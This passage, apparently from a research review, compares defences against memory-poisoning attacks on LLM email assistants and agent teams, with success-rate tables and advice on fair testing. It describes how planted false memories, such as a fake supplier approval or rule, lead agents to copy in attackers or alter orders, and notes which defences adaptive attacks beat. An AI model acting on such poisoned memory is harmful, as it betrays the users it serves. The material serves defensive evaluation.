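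Blocked sending is a form of information-flow control, like Fides and MemLineage. Das and colleagues prove that it stops this attack, since the hostile entry can act only in a session that retrieves it. The proof assumes that the developer has correctly listed every tool that brings in outside text and every tool that can send data out. Blocked sending doesn't prevent a false memory from distorting the assistant's answers.

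The table compares defences within each study. Leong's attack figures cover the seven models with stable results. Those from Das and colleagues are for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a memory system that searches excerpts of old conversations.

| Study and defence | Attack success | Benign task success | Kind of task | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leong: none | 99.6% | 100% | One email, no memory needed | 1 |
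| Leong: two filters on the user's request | 100% each | 100% | Same | 1 |
| Leong: two checks on retrieved documents | 100% each | 100% | Same | 1 |
| Leong: security rules in the prompt | 100% | 100% | Same | 1 |
| Leong: Memory Sandbox | 0% | 100% | Same | 1 |
| Das and colleagues: none | 85% | 99% | Seven kinds of email-assistant task, six needing memory | 1 |
| Das and colleagues: user messages only | 5% | 89% | Same | 1 |
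| Das and colleagues: no writing after reading email | 5% | 71% | Same | 1 |
| Das and colleagues: short entries | 30% | 89% | Same | 1 |
| Das and colleagues: blocked sending | 0% | 71% | Same | 1 |

Only the second study measured tasks that need memory, so the table does not show that Memory Sandbox is better than blocked sending. Das and colleagues also tested Gemini with no memory at all. It scored 100% on replies whose content the user had fully specified, but averaged only 18% over the seven kinds of task. Even deleting the whole memory might therefore appear harmless on a task like Leong's.

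### Which work each defence prevents

Across both models and all four types of memory, the defences lowered average success on benign tasks by 4 to 29 points, but losses varied widely between kinds of task. In the set-up shown in the table, storing only user messages reduced success at recalling the assistant's own earlier answers from 95% to 25%, but did not reduce success on the other six kinds of task. Stopping writes to memory after the assistant read email reduced success to zero on two kinds of task, both of which required it to remember something from a session in which it had read email.

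Blocked sending also reduced success on two kinds of task to zero, because the assistant could no longer read an email and reply to it. In a third kind, the assistant answers an email using details from earlier sessions. Das and colleagues expect the policy to block this reply too, but they report 100% success, perhaps because the scoring did not require the email to go out. The average success rate of 71% may therefore be too high. It would fall to about 56% if this third kind of task counted as a failure.

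Short entries caused smaller losses spread over several tasks, but were less reliable against attackers who adapted. When Gemini kept its memory as an explicit list, benign task success fell from 74% to 59%, while attack success stayed at 85%.

The best defence therefore depends on the user's tasks. Das and colleagues define sets of weights for different users, using their own judgement because they found no public data on how people use such assistants. For someone who mainly asks the assistant to remember things, blocking memory writes after the assistant reads email scores 91% and storing only user messages scores 87%. For someone who mostly handles email, the scores are 72% and about 90%.

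For the purchasing team, storing only user messages would keep the $500 rule and exclude the false supplier approval, but would also lose the researcher's prices and the buyer's record of orders. Stopping an agent from writing to memory after it reads outside material would leave the researcher with almost no memory, since it reads web pages all day. A block on sending would have to cover the payment tool as well as email, and could then stop every order that relied on a web price.

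### A fair test for teams

A test for teams should start with tasks that the team cannot complete without earlier messages. To find them, the tester can run the undefended team with and without memory and keep the tasks it usually completes only with memory. For example, the user could change the delivery address on Monday and ask for the order on Tuesday. Tasks that need no memory are still useful, but they should be scored separately so that they don't hide losses on the tasks that do. The undefended team must also have access to the necessary information. When Bhowmik shortened conversations to 150 turns, only 266 of 999 questions kept all the evidence needed to answer them. Including the other 733 would have measured the effect of the shortening instead of the effect of the defences.

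The team should be identical with and without each defence, including its models, roles, tools and topology. An earlier version of Bhowmik's study found that one defence reduced accuracy by 4.4 points, but 2.9 of those points came from running it on a different model. A dummy defence that does nothing is also worth including. In Bhowmik's tests, a provenance check never blocked anything, yet accuracy on one conversation differed by 9 points from the undefended run. A real defence would have to produce a larger change than that before anyone could confidently credit the defence.

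Testers need to confirm that an attack works without a defence before they credit the defence with stopping it. Leong's first screening of 21 leading models found no successful attacks in 210 runs, but the false rule was missing from the documents the agents searched. Later, a bug that discarded saved text made GPT-5.1 look safe in all 10 runs; once the bug was fixed, the attack succeeded in 10 out of 10.

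The task must also make it possible for the attack to take effect. GPT-5.4 never emailed the attacker in 40 runs when the user asked only for a draft and gave it no content. When the user supplied the content and asked it to send the email, it copied in the attacker in all 20 runs. For a team of agents, the tester should record separately whether the false approval enters memory, reaches the buyer and changes an order.

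Attackers should know the defence and get the same number of attempts against each one. Das and colleagues found that attacks tailored to GPT-5-mini succeeded in 85% of cases when its memory stored extracted facts, but never when reused unchanged on GPT-5. They expect attacks tailored to GPT-5 to succeed more often, but did not run them because of the expense. In a team of agents, an adaptive attack would have to be tested through the whole chain, since its text must be kept in both the researcher agent's notes and the orchestrator's summaries.

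The ordinary tasks should include harmless messages that look unusual. For example, a supplier may really have changed its bank details, an auditor may need copies of all orders, or one agent may correctly contradict three others. Leong's attack-free runs contained no such messages, so they could not show whether the defences would block them. The test should record false alarms and whether the team still finishes the task.

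Repeated runs are essential because a single ordering of sessions could make the same system look safe or badly exposed. When Das and colleagues shuffled the 100 harmless sessions 20 times, attack success had standard deviations of 43 and 33 percentage points for the two types of memory they examined. Bhowmik ran each condition three times, counted a question as correct if the answer was right in most runs, and compared answers to the same questions with and without a defence.

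Using the same tasks for both conditions makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a team completes 80 of 100 tasks without a defence and 75 with it. If the two conditions used different tasks, the 95% margin of error on the 5-point drop would be about 12 points either way. If they used the same tasks, and the team failed 10 tasks only with the defence and 5 only without it, the margin would be about 7.5 points. Even then, 100 tasks are too few to establish that the defence lowers the completion rate. Getting the margin down to 2.5 points would take about 900 tasks.

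Finally, the test should combine defences, because their effects don't simply add up. Removing both memory reading and document search stopped attacks on GPT-5.1 that removing memory reading alone did not stop. In Bhowmik's study, the extra tokens used by the two checks that called a model did add up, to 4.5%, but accuracy with all four defences was the same as with one of them. Some software faults may also appear only when defences are combined. In an early version of Bhowmik's combined system, one defence lost access to the memory store and failed on every question.

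Four defences can be combined in 16 ways, counting none and all. A smaller design has ten conditions: no defence, each defence alone, all four together, and all four with one left out. Testing these on stars, chains and meshes, with 900 tasks and three repeats, still takes 81,000 team runs before any attacks are added. A tester with less money would do better to compare fewer defences than to cut the number of tasks, because with fewer tasks the margins of error may be too wide to rank any of the ten conditions.
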